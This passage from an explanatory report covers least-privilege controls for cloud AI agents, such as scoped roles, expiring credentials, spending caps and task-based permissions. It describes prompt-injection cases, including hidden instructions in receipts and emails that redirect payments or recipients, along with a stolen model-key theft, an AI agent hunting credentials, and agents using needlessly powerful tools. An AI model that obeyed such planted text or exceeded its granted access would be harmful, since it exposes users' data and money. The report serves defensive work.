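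The classification affects who has to do the work. Microsoft's fix protected every customer automatically, whereas Google's and AWS's advice protects only customers who read it and replace the default. People who use a starter toolkit are probably among the least likely to do so. If the shop's builder used the toolkit, the shop should assume that an attacker who can run code in one agent can also reach the others in the same AWS account.

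## Which permission rules limit what one compromise can reach?

The furniture shop can't rule out an attacker taking over one of its agents, but it can limit in advance what that attacker could reach. Permissions let an attacker move from one identity to the next, so many of the rules remove permissions. Others make a stolen credential less useful or an altered agent harder to publish.

Without such rules, permissions tend to pile up. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes how this commonly happens when an agent's request fails, somebody adds a permission to clear the error, and nobody removes it.

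### One identity per agent, with named resources

Giving each agent its own identity limits what a compromise can reach when each identity has only the permissions its agent needs. An attacker who controls the shop's support agent then can't use permissions that only the ordering agent needs. If the shop's three agents have separate identities but the same wildcard permissions, each can still reach as much as it would under a shared role, and the shop gains only clearer logs.

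All agents need a few of the same permissions, such as writing logs and calling a model. Google Cloud suggests granting these to every agent in a project at once, and granting access to data one agent at a time. The group grant saves work, but it also covers agents added later, so it is a bad way to grant any access to data.

The next step is to name the resources. The sample execution role that AWS publishes contains a statement much like this one, which lets an agent download any packaged program from the account's store in one region:

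```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer", "ecr:BatchGetImage"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ecr:eu-west-1:111122223333:repository/*"
}
```

The documentation for the AgentCore toolkit from AWS includes a narrower version that names one agent's repository. For the support agent, only the resource changes:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer", "ecr:BatchGetImage"],
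  "Resource": "arn:aws:ecr:eu-west-1:111122223333:repository/support-agent"
}
```

In Unit 42's test of AgentCore's default roles, researchers downloaded another agent's program to find the identifier of that agent's memory store. The narrower statement blocks that download.

Some permissions need a wildcard, so a reviewer can't delete every one. AWS's sample role also lets the agent request a login token for the program store, and that permission has to cover "*" because the request isn't tied to a particular repository. Another statement lets the agent send performance figures to any resource, but a condition limits them to AgentCore's own category. A wildcard with a tight condition can be safer than a long, unchecked list of named resources.

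AWS's IAM Access Analyzer tool drafts a narrower policy from the log of what a role has done. This is a good starting point for a builder who doesn't know which permissions the agent uses. The draft will miss anything the agent does only once a year, such as a stocktake. If an attacker has already been using the role, the draft could include the permissions the attacker used.

### An example with 40 resources

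The figures in this example are invented. The shop has grown to ten agents, each with its own memory store, packaged program (image), storage bucket and secret, for a total of 40 resources. In a given year, each agent has a 2% chance of being compromised, and one administrator, who can reach everything, has a 1% chance.

The expected exposure is the number of resources that attackers would reach in an average year. It is the sum, across all identities, of each identity's chance of compromise multiplied by the number of resources it can reach.

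| Design | Ten agents | Administrator | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad roles: every agent reaches all 40 | 10 × 0.02 × 40 = 8 | 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Narrow roles: every agent reaches its own 4 | 10 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Narrow roles, plus an interpreter that two agents share | (8 × 0.02 × 4) + (2 × 0.02 × 13) = 1.16 | 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 | 1.56 |

In the last row, the shared code interpreter's role can read every bucket, so each of the two agents that use it can reach 13 resources, made up of its own four and the other nine agents' buckets.

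Narrow roles cut the expected exposure by 86% but don't make a compromise less likely. In all three designs, the chance that an attacker takes over at least one of the 11 identities in a year is about 19%, if compromises are independent.

The interpreter raises the exposure by 30%. A reviewer could easily miss the reason because the bucket access comes from the interpreter's role, not the agents' own roles.

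The administrator contributes 0.4 in every row. That is less than 5% of the total under broad roles but a third of the 1.2 under narrow ones, so once the shop has narrowed its agents' roles, it should protect the administrator's account next. Halving the administrator's chance of compromise would lower the total by 0.2, as much as removing one resource from all ten agents' roles. Protecting the account is probably easier, since the agents presumably need their four remaining resources.

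The sums count a resource twice if two attackers reach it in the same year. Correcting for this lowers the 8.4 to about 7.6 and barely changes the 1.2. The sums also treat every resource as equally valuable, although a secret might open a database outside the 40. A flaw in software that all ten agents share could expose them together. If each agent's chance of compromise stayed at 2%, this would make the worst year much worse without changing the average.

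### Ceilings, and who may attach a role

Narrow roles offer little protection if an attacker can widen them. On AWS, an administrator can give a role a permission boundary, a second list of permissions alongside the role's policy. The role can do only what both allow. Suppose an attacker signs in as the shop's builder and adds the finance team's bucket to the support agent's policy. If the boundary leaves that bucket out, the agent still can't open it. This works only if the builder can't change or remove the boundary.

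Service control policies similarly limit permissions in all of an organisation's agent accounts, including for the administrators of those accounts. In the 40-resource example, a rule that stopped the administrator from reading the ten secrets would reduce the administrator's share of the exposure from 0.4 to 0.3. Whoever manages the organisation-wide rules then has the most dangerous account, but that person rarely needs to sign in.

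Google's equivalent, a principal access boundary, limits which resources an agent can use, whatever its other permissions. Customers can also write deny policies, which block particular actions. According to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*, allow and deny policies for agent identities are now generally available.

Deny rules are easy to get wrong. A comment in Google Cloud's sample deny policy describes it as preventing agents from creating or deleting buckets, but the policy blocks the permissions for creating roles and deleting buckets, so an agent with enough access could still create a bucket. The safest way to check a deny rule is to attempt the forbidden action from a test agent.

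#### Attaching roles

In BeyondTrust's tests, attaching an existing powerful role to a new agent or interpreter was enough, so an attacker may not need to edit a role. A company can block this by limiting which roles a builder may attach.

According to AWS, holders of the ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore can attach only roles with "BedrockAgentCore" in the name, and they can't create execution roles. An administrator who puts that word in the name of a powerful role therefore makes the role available to every builder with the policy. The policy also lets its holders read and change any secret whose name begins with "bedrock-agentcore", so the shop shouldn't give it to a builder who doesn't need the other agents' passwords.

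AWS also publishes optional permissions that let people create execution roles through its web console. These restrict the names of the new roles and their policies, but not what the policies allow. Someone who has both these permissions and the full-access policy could give an agent more access than they have themselves, unless the company requires a permission boundary on every new role.

The role's trust policy can also limit what a compromise reaches. AWS's template lets any AgentCore resource in the customer's account take on the role. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* recommends naming a single runtime where possible, which would stop a builder from attaching the support agent's role to a new interpreter. The runtime may not have an identifier until somebody creates it, so the builder may have to tighten the policy afterwards. Some trust policies lack even the template's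 limits. Trend Micro's *Cross-Service Confused Deputy Prevention for AgentCore* rates this as a high risk, because an attacker elsewhere might trick the AgentCore service into taking on the role.

### Expiring credentials and unreadable secrets

LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked after 136 days. AWS recommends that agents use temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, so that a copy found in a log or public file after that no longer works.

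Credential expiry does much less against an attacker who acts quickly, as at Trigger.dev, where the vandalism took only ten minutes. An attacker who still controls the agent can also request a new credential whenever the old one expires.

It helps to limit what each credential can do as well as how long it lasts. On AWS, whoever requests a temporary credential can attach a session policy, and the credential then has only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow. While the support agent handles a customer's ticket, it could use a credential that opens only that customer's folder.

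AWS says that the permissions of an AgentCore agent's execution role apply to everything the agent does, and that customers can't narrow them for a single request in the runtime's settings. The agent can request a narrower credential itself, which would limit the damage from a mistake made with that credential. But any code inside the agent's virtual machine can still get the role's full credentials from the metadata service. Stopping an attacker who can run code there requires an execution role that is already narrow and a program outside the machine that issues the credential for each ticket.

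Companies can also restrict where and when a credential works. AWS lets customers accept requests only from approved networks or regions, or at approved times of day. These conditions leave the role's permissions unchanged, but a thief who copies the credential to a computer outside the approved network or region can't use it there. Google's certificate-bound tokens have a similar effect by default. Builders can turn this protection off if several agents need to share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

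#### Secrets

Some secrets can't expire within the hour because the service they unlock accepts only a fixed password or key. The platform can at least stop displaying them once they're saved, as Vercel does with its "Secret" variables, so that an attacker who signs in as a builder can't copy them.

Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables* lists some related protections:

- Nobody can turn a saved Secret into a readable variable, so a thief can't get around the rule by changing the type.
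- Vercel removes Secrets from build logs, but only if they are at least 32 characters long. A 20-character database password could still appear there.
- A team's owner can require every Secret to have a different value in production. A password stolen from a test version of the agent then won't open the real customer database.

Builders on Vercel have to choose the right type for each variable. Vercel used to let a team make every production variable unreadable, but retired that rule because it also hid ordinary settings that developers needed to check. A hurried builder can now save a password as a readable "Config" variable, even on a team that previously prevented this.

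Hiding a value from the dashboard also makes no difference to an attacker inside the platform, such as Railway's.

### A second person's approval

An attacker who steals the builder's login can rewrite the support agent's instructions without changing its permissions. Requiring a second person to approve each version blocks this, provided that nobody can approve a change they proposed.

AgentCore supports such a split for its registry, the catalogue of agents and tools. AWS has separate permissions for submitting and approving entries, so the shop could give the first to the builder and the second to the support manager. But approving an entry doesn't control what runs, so a thief with the builder's login could skip the registry if that login can also update the live agent directly. To prevent this, the shop would have to reserve the update permission for a release system that accepts only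 approved versions.

Two stolen tokens were enough to meet LiteLLM's two-person rule, so the approver should have to do something that an attacker can't do with a stolen token, such as confirming the release on a particular device.

The same rule can apply to agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes a framework for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Where possible, agents propose changes that people review before they take effect. Kubernetes also rejects certain requests from agents, such as deleting a program or reducing its running copies to zero. This check works even if an attacker steals an agent's token and contacts Kubernetes directly. Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the framework works.

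### Limits on traffic and spending

An outbound network limit restricts where a hijacked agent can send stolen data by blocking all connections except those on a list. In Narasimha's example, an agent can reach only the service that looks up internet addresses, one model, and a gateway that passes its requests to tools. The list identifies outside services by name, because their numerical addresses change.

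An attacker may still be able to use a permitted service. The shop's agents need Amazon's storage service to load their programs, for instance, and an attacker could use the same service to copy data to a bucket in another account. AWS therefore recommends restricting that connection to the bucket that holds the programs. It also lets administrators require every agent to run inside an approved network, so a builder can't avoid the limits by deploying an agent elsewhere.

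The support agent's email is harder to restrict. Messages to the right customer and to a thief both go through the shop's usual mail service, so a network rule can't distinguish them. Each message's recipient has to be checked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which least privilege can apply: which tools are available to the agent, whether it needs a tool at this step, what values it passes to the tool, how much data the tool returns, and what the agent may pass on to other agents. Checking the recipient falls under the third level, because the address is a value the agent passes to the email tool.

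On AgentCore, customers can write rules for individual requests in a policy language called Cedar, and the platform's gateway enforces them. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* assigns separate roles to the gateway and its administrators, so an attacker who gets the gateway's role doesn't automatically get permission to change its rules. AWS warns that a gateway protects an agent only if nobody can reach the agent without going through it.

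#### Spending caps

A thief who copies an AI model key can use it from anywhere, as happened after the attack on Railway, so restricting the agent's network access doesn't help. A spending cap limits the loss on each key. If the support agent normally spends $200 a month and the shop caps its key at $400, a thief can cost the shop a few hundred dollars at most.

The model provider has to enforce the cap, because the thief's requests never pass through the shop's platform. But the real agent also stops working once the thief has used up the money. An alert at $250 would give the shop a chance to replace the key before that happens. A cap doesn't protect data, and it needs adjusting when the shop gets busier.

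### Permissions for a single task

Even with all these rules, the support agent's role still lets it read every customer's record. Several recent proposals would replace this standing access with permissions that last for one task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the general idea. It would have developers limit an agent to its current task, the companies that use the agent decide when it must ask for more access, and cloud platforms supply the isolated environments in which these limits hold.

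Ordinary OAuth permissions are too coarse to limit a compromise tightly, because they typically name an operation, such as making a payment, without specifying the amount or the recipient. A service could offer a separate permission for each combination, but 20 possible amounts and 100 suppliers would require 2,000 permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a system that derives the permission from the user's request. "Pay this supplier £80" would authorise only that payment, and the permission would end once the agent had made it.

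PAuth suits the shop's ordering agent, which takes requests from staff, but is a poor fit for the support agent, which takes them from strangers. If an attacker's ticket asks for another customer's address, a permission derived from the ticket would cover that address. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the related concern that a manipulated request could produce a broader permission than the user intended. The shop would have to combine the ticket with its own rule, such as one that lets customers see only their own orders.

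Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, combines the task with fixed rules in this way. An agent gets a permission only if three checks agree:

1. The permission is within a ceiling for the department that uses the agent.
2. A small language model reads the description of the task and predicts that the agent will need it.
3. The company's policy doesn't forbid combining it with the other permissions requested.

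In tests on invented office tasks, this removed far more unneeded access than the department ceiling did alone, though it sometimes withheld a permission that the task required. Because the small model sets permissions before the agent starts work, text that the agent reads later can't add any. A hostile task description can still mislead the model, for example when the task is a support ticket written by a stranger. If that happens, the department ceiling and the company's policy have to limit the damage.

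An agent may also use more access than it needs even when nobody is attacking it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. It proposes telling the agent how much privilege each option requires, so it can plan to use weaker tools. This could reduce accidents, but a hijacked agent may ignore the information, so the shop would still need limits that the agent can't override.

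### Permissions for effects

Wei and Xiong want permissions to describe the effects of a call. An ordinary permission allows an agent to call a function, such as "send email", while an effect is what the call does, such as "disclose this summary to Alice". In their model, AGAC, an effect consists of an action, the resource it acts on, any recipients, and an amount where one applies.

Before a task starts, a trusted service issues a grant that lists the effects the task may have. Call this set C. Each tool also has an effect contract, a signed description of everything a particular call could do, including passing data to third parties. An enforcement point outside the agent then checks every call, c, against the rule

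Effects(*c*) ⊆ κ(*c*) ⊆ C

Here Effects(*c*) is what the call actually does, κ(*c*) is what its contract lists, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The enforcement point checks that the listed effects are within C, but it relies on the contract to list every actual effect. If every contract is accurate and no call avoids the check, the agent can't cause any effect outside C, even when hostile text influences which calls it attempts, because that text can't add to the grant.

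Wei and Xiong illustrate this with an assistant that prepares a quarterly expense summary for a user's manager, Alice:

1. The grant allows the assistant to read that quarter's receipts and disclose the summary to Alice, once she has approved it. It expires after 24 hours.
2. The grant doesn't cover disclosing the receipts to an outside service, so the system first offers a plan that writes the summary locally.
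3. One receipt contains an instruction to copy the summary to Bob in finance. If the assistant tries, the contract for that email lists a disclosure to Bob. The grant doesn't include it, and the mail system refuses to send the message.

The result depends on how precise the grant is. If the user had approved both Alice and Bob as recipients, the text in the receipt could have led the assistant to choose Bob.

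The contract must also account for the recipient's address. If a tool's contract specifies only that it sends email to someone, the enforcement point can't confirm that a message will go to Alice, so it refuses even a legitimate message to her. It also refuses calls to a tool whose contract is missing or describes an older version, so if an update makes a tool start forwarding data, the tool can't keep running under its old contract.

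#### Other agents and shared budgets

As with Ganesan's mandates, an agent can pass on part of its grant to another agent but can't add to it. In the example, a second agent that reviews the summary may read it but not send it to anyone. If the first agent is hijacked, it can't use a more powerful agent as a confused deputy, because that agent works under the first agent's smaller grant.

Limits on amounts need separate treatment, because two agents that are each allowed one purchase can together buy two items. Wei and Xiong use a shared ledger that reserves the money before each purchase, in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Once the first agent has reserved the budget, the second agent's request fails.

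An attacker could still split a theft across tasks. Suppose the support agent may refund up to £50 per ticket (the figures here are invented). The attacker could then obtain £2,000 through forty tickets without exceeding the limit on any of them. A second budget covering all the agent's tasks, such as £300 a day for refunds, would limit such losses.

#### Effects that nobody can undo

Wei and Xiong sort effects by whether they can be reversed. An agent can have standing permission to read data or make changes that can be corrected later, but disclosures, payments and physical actions need fresh approval from a person. This is sensible for a large refund but awkward for the support agent, because every reply discloses something and can't be unsent. Applied strictly, the rule would leave tickets that arrive at night waiting for an employee. The shop would probably make an exception for telling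 a verified customer about their own order.

The hardest part of the design is writing accurate contracts. The shop can't see inside its email provider's software, so it would have to rely on the provider's description and on tests. If a contract left out an effect, the check would pass and nobody would notice. Someone who stole the key used to sign a tool's contracts could also forge them.

Wei and Xiong compared 55 existing systems with their model and found that none covers all of it. They have not yet measured how their own design performs in use, and they warn that companies may avoid it if the extra components add too much overhead.

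## How much damage does least privilege prevent, and where does it fail?

Researchers have tested permission systems simpler than Wei and Xiong's by attacking agents in simulated workplaces. In most of these tests, giving an agent only the tools its task required stopped most attacks. The attacks that still worked mostly used tools the agent needed for its job.

### AgentBound

The furniture shop's support agent might reach the ticketing system through an MCP server, a program that connects agents to tools. Many of these servers run on the same machine as the agent, with all the privileges of the account that started them. A server that only needs to look up delivery addresses could therefore also read login keys on that machine.

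Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, adapted an idea from Android phones, where every app declares the permissions it needs. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a server's code and documentation five times. Each time, it drafts a list of the capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or contacting other computers, and gives a reason for each.
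2. A stronger model compares the five drafts with the code and writes one final list, usually dropping capabilities that the server doesn't need.
3. The person who starts the server narrows each capability, for example to one folder or one web address.
4. The server runs in a container that blocks everything else.

The researchers generated lists for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Nearly three-quarters of the developers never replied. The paper reports 80.9% accuracy, which appears to mean that developers accepted 17 of the 21 lists they reached a verdict on.

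Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers. The automatic lists agreed with theirs on 96.5% of 816 decisions. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because most servers need only a few of the 17 capabilities and each one correctly left out counts as an agreement. Only 28 of the 48 lists matched completely. Most of the errors were omissions, which are safer because a missing permission breaks the tool and somebody notices, whereas an unneeded one can go unnoticed for years.

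The researchers tested AgentBound against 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight of the attacks and part of a ninth. For example, one map server contained altered code that tried to send requests to an attacker's computer. The requests failed because the container allowed connections only to Google's maps service.

AgentBound missed the other five. In one, a clock tool's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments the agent made through a different tool. The payment tool had permission to make payments, so AgentBound had nothing to block. Another server had a flaw that let an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input, but it needed access to that database to work.

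The container adds about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server starts and less than a millisecond to each operation. This is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. The researchers did not measure whether agents could still finish their work, which matters because 20 of the 48 lists contained at least one error.

### Attacks blocked and tasks completed

A useful test has to count completed tasks as well as stopped attacks, because a system that blocked every request would stop every attack. The AgentDojo benchmark gives an agent a task in a simulated bank, chat service, travel agency or office, and hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read. It then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded.

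Researchers have used AgentDojo to test several ways of limiting an agent. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes agents that run on seL4, an operating-system kernel with mathematical proofs of its correctness, and that can call only the functions their task needs. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also checks where important values, such as a payment's recipient, came from. *Progent* (2025) has a language model write rules for each task from the user's request.

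| System and model | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, GPT-4o mini | 48% | 7% | Down 10 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o | 46% | 5% | Down 3 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-5.4 | 33% | 0% | Down 7 points |
| *Progent*, first set of rules only, GPT-4o | 40% | 2.5% | About the same in its own tests |

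The tests used different parts and versions of the benchmark, so small differences between the rows mean little.

In the seL4 test, hostile text led the model to try forbidden functions 2,095 times, and the kernel refused every call. The researchers then replaced the model with a script that did whatever the attacker wanted, and the permissions still blocked 73% of attacks. The rest used only functions that the task needed.

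Those permissions were a best case, because the researchers took them from the benchmark's solution to each task. The shop's builder has no such solutions and would probably grant more permissions. The fall in completed tasks, from 68% to 58%, could be due to chance, since the test had only 37 ordinary tasks.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's check on argument values deals with some of the attacks that function-level permissions miss. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the recipient must appear in the request or another trusted source, not just in an email. An approved payment gets a signed token, which in the sample banking policy works once and expires after 30 seconds.

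No attack succeeded with GPT-5.4, which is impressive, but the result comes from a single run against a fixed set of attacks. Attackers who knew the defence might find gaps like those that remained with GPT-4o, where some attacks used values the policy didn't protect. The shop would also have to decide which sources to trust, because the request its agent acts on is a ticket written by a stranger. It could require each reply's address to come from the customer database.

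The two research groups disagree about how much Progent reduces agents' ability to complete tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that agents using it completed 68% of ordinary tasks, about 13 percentage points fewer than unprotected agents, because its rules often blocked legitimate values nobody had anticipated. Researchers may configure a rival system less carefully than their own, though. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents another rival to Progent, found that its system and Progent were about equally good at completing banking and office tasks under attack.

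#### Can a model restrain itself?

Without enforced limits, models easily misuse their privileges. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports average attack success rates of 79% for agents that plan their steps in advance and 91% for agents that decide as they go. The rate was far lower in the public competition described earlier, but that competition used different models and different rules for what counted as a successful attack. The rates depend so much on the test that a company shouldn't rely on a low one.

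Training agents to use less authority helps a little. It cut the rate of excess use by 7 percentage points in Tu and Tu's *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). They conclude that it is a useful extra layer but doesn't replace permission checks.

### The stolen model key

A theft that Read and McCarthy investigated shows how the details of one key's policy affect the damage. The key gave access to AI models on Amazon Bedrock. Its owner, a company that Wiz doesn't name, had entrusted it to a vendor that attackers later breached. The theft unfolded as follows:

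1. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tried the key during a one-minute sweep of stolen keys from several organisations. A request for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but one for Claude Opus 5.5 worked.
2. Over the next few days, a small program made between 14 and 120 calls a day, apparently to check that the key was still valid.
3. Four days after the first test, somebody tried one model after another from several companies. Every model answered except Fable.
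4. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage limits. Bulk use began 22 seconds afterwards.
5. Over the next thirty hours, the thief made about 800,000 calls, of which roughly 90% succeeded. The key then stopped working for the thief because somebody had dealt with the theft.

Amazon limits how quickly an account can call a model. The key's policy allowed routing across all of Amazon's regions, which spread the calls out, so Amazon rejected only about 6% of them for exceeding the limits. Three-quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models.

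| Rule | Likely effect on this theft |
|---|---|
| Accept the key only from the vendor's network | Blocks every call that Wiz describes, including the first test |
| Replace the key with one that expires within an hour | The first test might work, but the bulk use four days later would not |
| Cap spending | Limits the bill, but may also stop the owner's application |
| Allow only the models the application needs | Cuts the bill if the application can do without Opus |
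| Allow calls in one region only | Slows the thief, who would reach the usage limits sooner |
| Remove access to files and databases | Makes no difference to the bill, because the thief was calling models |
| Require a second factor when staff log in | Makes no difference, because the thief never logged in |

The network rule is the best of these if the vendor uses stable addresses, because the owner's application could keep working as before. It would fail against a thief who could still send requests from inside the vendor's systems. A short expiry time is also less reliable than it appears in this case. The thief could wait four days because the key was still valid, and might have used a short-lived key immediately.

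Restricting the region works only if the policy covers direct calls as well as automatic routing. The thief had also mapped which models were available in each region and could have called each region directly. Hiding the key from the vendor's dashboard, as Vercel does with its unreadable variables, might have prevented some kinds of theft but would not have limited what the thief could do with the key.

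A spending cap would have greatly reduced the loss. If each successful call had cost 5 cents (an invented price), the thief would have spent about $1,200 an hour and $36,000 in all. A $400 cap would have stopped the spending after 20 minutes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that real thefts of this kind have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars.

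### Where least privilege fails

#### Misuse within granted permissions

An attacker has little need for extra permissions when the agent's normal work already includes the action the attacker wants. About half the attacks that got past the seL4 permissions used the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes 78% of one group of cases to attacks that used the same type of action as the legitimate task.

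Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's results show that checking recipients and amounts helps. Another remedy is to keep hostile text away from agents that can act on it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* tests this on a team of five agents that process invoices. It uses a guideline called the Rule of Two, which says an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing private data and changing things.

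Each of the five agents followed least privilege individually, but the team did not, because the agent that read email passed text to agents with more permissions. The researchers sent an email that contained a genuine invoice and a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the agent changed the account in seven of those 23.

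The researchers then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the instruction reached no agent. The shop can't copy this fix exactly, because its support agent has to read what customers write. But it could let that agent draft refunds and have a separate program check them against the order before any money moves.

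#### Administrators and secret stores

Even under least privilege, somebody has to manage the permissions and some system has to hold the secrets. In the 40-resource example, narrowing the agents' roles did not reduce the administrator's exposure. The Railway attacker gained enough access to decrypt any customer's variables, so the attacker's limited time and interest in AI keys probably did more than permissions to keep the share of affected workspaces to 1.85%.

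Blocking most of an attacker's requests may not be enough if one permitted request gives access to a secrets store. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) describes attackers who read production secrets even though AWS refused other requests they made.

Few identities need wide access all the time. A company can divide its secret store so that each agent can open only its own secrets. It can also give administrators their full powers for an hour at a time, after a second person approves. In many damaging cases, the identity involved didn't need wide access. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, 2026) reports on a theft of AI access found by researchers at the security firm Fortinet. The thief used a long-lived key with full administrator rights, which no application needs just to call a model.

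#### Flaws beneath the rules

Permission rules work only if the software that enforces them works. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two vulnerabilities in AWS's development kit for AgentCore that could let attackers run commands in an agent's isolated environment and reach its credentials. Least privilege still helps here, because the stolen credentials give access only to what the agent's role allows.

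Least privilege helps much less when a server can't reliably identify who is making a request, because even carefully written permissions then offer little protection. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, which found that about 41% offered their tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers it tested had at least one authentication flaw.

One option is to make the enforcing software small enough to verify, as the seL4 kernel is. The prototype doesn't yet have that assurance because it ran in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover. A more practical option for the shop is to avoid depending on a single check. If another company hosts its customer database and requires proof of which customer is asking, a flaw in the agent platform won't automatically expose every record.

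#### Needs that nobody knows in advance

Progent partly answers Wei and Xiong's objection that an agent's needs depend on a plan it hasn't made yet. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. While the agent works, the model can propose new rules based on what the agent has learned.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, and P′ the proposed rules. Progent accepts the proposal automatically only if

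A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent can apply new rules automatically if they allow nothing that the old ones didn't. For example, it could restrict a permission to send messages so that the agent can message only Alice, but permission to use a new tool would need approval. Hostile text may influence the rules the model proposes, but it can't widen the agent's access unless the approver agrees.

The approver may be a person or an automatic rule, so the protection depends on how the company sets up approval. Progent also assumes that the original request is honest, so the shop would need fixed rules for tickets as well, as it would with PAuth. Progent lets a company set fixed rules that task-specific ones can't override.

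### The cost of narrower permissions

Companies could remove some permissions without breaking anything. The many idle agents Arrakis found, for example, had not used their access for months. Active agents can have spare access too. In one of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's controlled tests, the task needed four of the eight available permissions. Neither result measures how much access goes unused across cloud accounts in general.

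Removing permissions from working agents is harder. In Goel's small test, simple safeguards eliminated unsafe behaviour in three of four scenarios, though prompt injection still worked in half the runs. Task success fell from 70% to 60% when the agent was restricted to a list of approved tools, but with ten runs in each condition, that is a difference of one run and weak evidence of how much the restriction affects performance.

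Larger tests show that some designs interfere with ordinary tasks much more than others. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that two strict systems, IsolateGPT and CaMeL, stopped every attack but more than halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), IsolateGPT reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly blocked up to 20% of harmless activity in tasks that needed several tools. Both papers present competing systems that kept task success close to that of an unprotected agent.

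Complicated rules can also contradict each other. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's policy-checking software found a permission to delete customer records that no agent could use, because one rule required a second permission and another forbade holding both. An administrator who found this fault in production might well fix it by granting far too much access.

Least privilege can also fail when people have to approve too many requests. AgentBound asks for consent again whenever a server needs a different folder. Goel warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests and accept them all, but does not measure it. Suppose the shop's agent handles 200 tickets a day (an invented figure). If 2% need extra access, the support manager can consider all four requests properly. If half do, the manager faces 100 requests a day and will probably approve a hostile one eventually.

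Progent's main tests assumed that the user approved every request for wider access. A company choosing a permission system should check how the system performs under that assumption, since one that depends on attentive approvers may work much worse in a busy office.

### How fast would a company have to react?

A company can replace some of these restrictions with detection and revocation if it acts before much damage occurs. The time available depends on what the attacker wants.

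The cost of stolen model access grows with every call. In Wiz's case, if the owner had cancelled the key an hour after bulk use began, the thief would have made roughly 27,000 calls at the average rate, about 3% of the actual total. The owner also had four days' warning. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes several tools that check whether stolen AWS keys can call models, so a few unexpected calls from an unfamiliar address may be the first sign of a much larger theft.

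Responding within an hour can still be too slow. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that a victim can face a $100,000 bill within minutes. An employee who has to read an alert, find the key and check what depends on it won't finish in time, so an automatic spending cap protects better against this kind of loss.

The shop has even less time to respond when an attacker steals a secret. An attacker needs only one successful request to read the shop's database password, and the shop would have to change it before the attacker used it. Restricting which secrets an agent can read is therefore more valuable than restricting how many model calls it can make, since a cap and an alert can prevent much of the damage from excess calls.

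Slow attacks give defenders a better chance of stopping them. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that an AI agent spent two weeks searching for Amazon Bedrock credentials in an attack on Perplexity, an AI search company. The agent failed there but stole secrets from two other companies.

#### Automatic revocation

Software can react much faster than staff. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8. Every suspicious event, such as a refused request, reduces the score by 30%, and every normal action raises it slightly. After two suspicious events in a row, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after three, the system revokes all its permissions and isolates it. Each check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

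Automatic revocation works well against an attacker who keeps trying forbidden actions. An attacker who stays within the agent's permissions causes no refusals, and their actions raise the score unless something else marks those actions as suspicious. Like the permission rules, automatic revocation is therefore weakest against attackers who misuse permitted actions.

The score could also let attackers shut the agent down. At the default settings, an agent needs about 80 normal actions to recover from one suspicious event. A stranger could take the shop's support agent offline by submitting tickets that lead it to make three requests that are refused. Keeping a separate score for each ticket would avoid this, but an attacker could then get a fresh score by opening a new ticket.

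#### Access that survives revocation

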